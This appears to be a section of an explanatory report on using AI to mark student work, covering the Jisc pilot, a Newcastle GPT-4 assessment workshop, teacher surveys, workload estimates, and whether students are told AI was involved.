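Jisc, the UK's technology agency for colleges and universities, began a year-long pilot in 2025 to find out whether AI could reduce marking work in a way acceptable to staff and students. Some participants used the education products Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic, while others set up their own assistants in ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Jisc let participants decide most of the arrangements but required human oversight wherever AI marked or commented on students' work.

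Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* describes two problems from the first months. Staff found that the model's feedback could influence their own view of the work, especially when it looked like a complete evaluation. They also risked glancing at the work and the feedback and clicking "next".

Jisc at first put the second problem down to a lack of diligence, but later saw that staff expected to be able to trust the output to some extent because they had joined a project meant to save them time. They could not see the point of using AI if they had to study both the essay and the feedback closely. A university can't fix this by telling staff to be more careful, because those who were careful would lose the time they had been promised.

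In one approach that Jisc says worked, the teacher read the work and made notes before seeing the model's feedback. The teacher then compared the two and gave the model notes on both, and the model wrote a second draft. To save time, the teacher concentrated on overall quality and a few features that stood out, while the model went through the marking criteria and wrote the detailed comments.

Jisc calls this dual marking, but it differs from the blind double marking in Estonia's school-leaving exam. In the pilot, the teacher may never have applied each criterion independently, and the model rewrote its feedback to fit the teacher's notes. Agreement between the teacher and the second draft therefore doesn't show that either was right. The arrangement should still make it harder for teachers to approve feedback without reading the essay.

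Graide, by contrast, works without a language model. It finds links between features of students' answers and comments the teacher has already written, then suggests those comments for similar answers. If a teacher has written "You need to state the units" on several physics answers, Graide can suggest it for the next answer with the same fault. The teacher then only has to decide whether the comment fits the new answer.

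That should be easier than checking a page of new prose, since the teacher already knows what the comment means and when it applies. But Graide repeats a teacher's mistakes, and an unusual answer may have no earlier comment that fits. Like a scoring engine, it needs someone to mark some work first.

Jisc collected these findings from community sessions, feedback forms and individual conversations. *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* gives no participant numbers, timings or error counts. It describes difficulties that staff noticed, but staff could not report wrong marks they had missed. Colleges and universities that join such a pilot are also likely to be more interested in oversight than most.

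### A teaching portfolio in 13 minutes

In Australia, final-year student teachers must complete a teaching performance assessment. They submit a portfolio of lesson plans, pupils' work and reflections on their teaching, and experienced teacher educators judge it against professional standards. In *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment*, Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system built on GPT-4 could help assessors at the University of Newcastle, where assessing one portfolio usually takes three to four hours.

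Six assessors took part in a single workshop. Each marked one portfolio without AI, on literacy teaching, and then another with AI, on mathematics teaching. The system matched extracts from the portfolio to the criteria, suggested scores and drafted feedback. Assessors were supposed to form their own judgement before looking at the system's output, and they made the final decision.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
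|---|---|---|
| Average marking time | 79 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| Mental demand (0–100, as rated by assessors) | 90 | 45 |
| Standards covered in the feedback, out of seven | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Words of feedback per standard | 47 | 89 |
| Feedback that cited evidence | 33% | 78% |

The size of the time saving is uncertain for several reasons. Every assessor used AI on the second portfolio, which may have been easier, after practising on the first. The times with AI are approximate. One assessor took 175 minutes without AI, although the session was meant to last 90. Excluding that assessor reduces the average saving from 65 minutes to 49, which is still about 82 per cent. Ersozlu and colleagues present the results as a pilot and warn against attributing these differences to AI alone.

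The assessors said they saved time by writing less and covering the criteria more systematically, and denied scrutinising the evidence less. That is difficult to believe if the 13 minutes include all their reading. The feedback with AI was about 600 words long and would take two or three minutes to read, which leaves around ten for the portfolio. An assessor could check a few quoted extracts in that time but would struggle to notice what the system had left out.

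The study also compared the system's feedback with the assessors'. In 52 per cent of the judgements, the two identified similar strengths and weaknesses. In another 26 per cent they agreed overall but emphasised different evidence, and in 15 per cent they reached different conclusions. In the remaining 7 per cent, the system found evidence that the assessors hadn't mentioned. Disagreement was more common when the evidence was thin or depended on context. Assessors softened overly definite claims and added details about the classroom. The disagreements also led them to recheck the evidence and explain their reasoning.

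This is a sensible use for a second opinion, but it doesn't show that the final decisions were better. Ersozlu and colleagues don't report how many scores the assessors changed, and they had no reference mark to show who was right. Their conclusion that the system improved consistency and fairness relies mainly on the layout of the feedback and on what six people thought of it. Less experienced assessors' feedback changed the most. They may have needed the most help, but may also have been the least able to recognise a weak judgement in well-organised prose.

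### Written policy and actual practice

England's Department for Education allows teachers to use AI for marking. Its *Artificial intelligence in schools* (2023) requires them to check that the output is accurate and appropriate, and leaves them and their school responsible for it. Later training materials limit AI use to "low-stakes" marking and call for teachers to be open about it, according to the BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says*.

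It's unclear how much of this reaches classrooms. The department published resources on safe AI use for school leaders in June 2025. By December, more than four-fifths of leaders had heard of them, but only around 35 per cent had used them. The department's survey groups marking with feedback, plagiarism checks and other assessment, so it can't show whether teachers use AI only for low-stakes work.

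Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public school teachers in February and March 2026. It found that 58 per cent had received no guidance, not even informal advice, on using AI for grading and feedback. Among those who had received some, 36 per cent said it encouraged them to use AI, 10 per cent said it discouraged them, and 54 per cent said it did neither. About four in five teachers therefore had either no guidance on grading and feedback or guidance that neither encouraged nor discouraged AI use, and only about 4 per cent had been discouraged.

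Schools have been quicker to supply AI tools than to set rules for using them. In the Ipsos survey, 44 per cent of teachers said their school provided AI software, but 23 per cent said it had a formal policy on how teachers should use AI. A policy wouldn't guarantee that teachers check AI output well, but without one it is hard for a teacher to know whether a report grade counts as low-stakes, or for a parent to argue that the teacher broke a rule.

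### Time, knowledge and authority to reject a mark

Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates the workload for a lecturer who writes 200 words of feedback on each of 50 essays of 1,500 words. The lecturer must read 75,000 words and write 10,000. If the lecturer reads 250 words a minute and writes 20, reading takes five hours and writing takes 8 hours 20 minutes, for a total of 13 hours 20 minutes.

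| How the lecturer works | Reading essays | Feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes all the feedback | 5 h | 8 h 20 min | 13 h 20 min |
| Reads AI feedback of the same length | 5 h | 40 min | 5 h 40 min |
| Reads AI feedback five times as long | 5 h | 3 h 20 min | 8 h 20 min |

The reading speeds are invented, and the table leaves out the time spent deciding on a mark or correcting the feedback. It still shows that a model can save a good deal of time even if the lecturer reads every essay, though long feedback, like that from the models in OpRaise, reduces the saving. An 82 per cent saving, like the one in the Newcastle workshop, would leave this lecturer less than two and a half hours, about half the time needed to read the essays once. A department that expects savings on that scale is in effect asking staff not to read the work. In the Brussels mathematics courses, where a person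 looked at every answer, the saving was 23 per cent.

So far, few teachers report savings that large for their work as a whole. In the Ipsos survey, 43 per cent of AI users saved less than an hour a week or no time. In the YouGov poll for Bett, 55 per cent of teachers worked the same hours as before. On Teacher Tapp, 35 per cent of teachers who had never used AI thought it wouldn't save time because they would have to check the output.

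Surveys of training give only an indirect idea of whether reviewers know enough. By autumn 2025, half of US teachers had attended at least one training session on AI (Langreo, 2025, *Teacher AI Training Is Rising Fast*). In the UK, a member responding to the National Education Union's *State of education* survey wrote that staff "are not trained to use it properly, but are using it". But a session on AI can't teach a history teacher to recognise a good chemistry answer, and to reject a mark with confidence, a reviewer needs to know the subject and the standard as well as how the software tends to fail.

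Authority to overrule the AI is less of a problem for a teacher who chooses to use a chatbot and sets the final mark alone than for staff whose institution buys the system and plans their hours around it. Assessors at Newcastle could override the output, but they did so in a workshop with paid time and no queue of portfolios. If a university paid tutors for ten minutes per essay, assuming that AI did the rest, tutors would be formally allowed to reject the output, but anyone who did so and marked the essay properly would be working partly unpaid.

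### Whether students are told

The Department for Education asks teachers to be transparent about using AI, but Ipsos didn't ask teachers whether they told students when AI had helped to mark their work. Its survey covered teachers' own AI use, their schools' policies and their students' behaviour. Anthropic's records don't show this disclosure either, since a lecturer would normally tell students in class or on the course website.

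Some teachers may not tell students that AI is involved because they don't realise it themselves. Copeland notes that companies already advertise AI grading built into universities' course management software, where it may be one button among many. Lecturers who do know may still keep quiet if students are likely to object. Copeland cites studies from South Africa and South Korea in which students distrusted AI as a grader, and the staff and students in OpRaise's focus groups had similar worries.

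Victor Lee, who studies education at Stanford University, explains in *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing* (Stephens, 2026) that a teacher who gives feedback is also telling the student, "I paid attention to what you said". A student who receives 200 words signed by a lecturer will reasonably assume that the lecturer read the essay. If the lecturer read only the model's comments and signed them without saying so, the student has been misled even if every comment is correct.

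Students can contest a mark more effectively if they know how it was decided. If a model proposed the mark, a strange comment could be a sign that it misread the essay, and the student would have good grounds to ask for a fresh reading. The same comment may be no reason to doubt the mark if a person chose it and the model only tidied the comments. A notice that AI "assisted with marking" would be true in both cases, so the student also needs to know who chose the mark and whether that person read the essay.
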